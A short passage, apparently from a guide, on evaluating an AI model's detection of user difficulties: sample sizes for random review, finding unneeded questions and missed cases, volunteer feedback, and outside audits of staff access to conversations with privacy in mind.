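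Volunteers may behave differently from other users, so the team will sometimes need a random sample, and it should calculate the size in advance. If reviewers read *n* random conversations and find no examples of a problem, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 3/*n* of all conversations. If they find none in 300, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000, and reading another 2,700 people's chats might be justified for a rare but serious problem, but not for clumsy wording.

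To check whether a question was unneeded, reviewers usually need only the flagged message, the assistant's question and the user's answer, with names and addresses removed. Missed difficulties are harder to find because they are in messages the system didn't flag. If the system misses one difficulty in every 100 messages, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 messages to find 30. Asking volunteers whether the assistant overlooked something takes less work and exposes far less of their conversations. Another model could search the unflagged messages first, but it may miss the same cases as the original system.

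An outside auditor can rerun the invented tests, check the counts and inspect the code that sends labels to other systems without seeing any user's messages. The auditor should also see the log of which staff opened which conversations and why. If reviewers opened 5,000 conversations in a month when the plan allowed 300, the company has a privacy problem even if the assistant passed every test.
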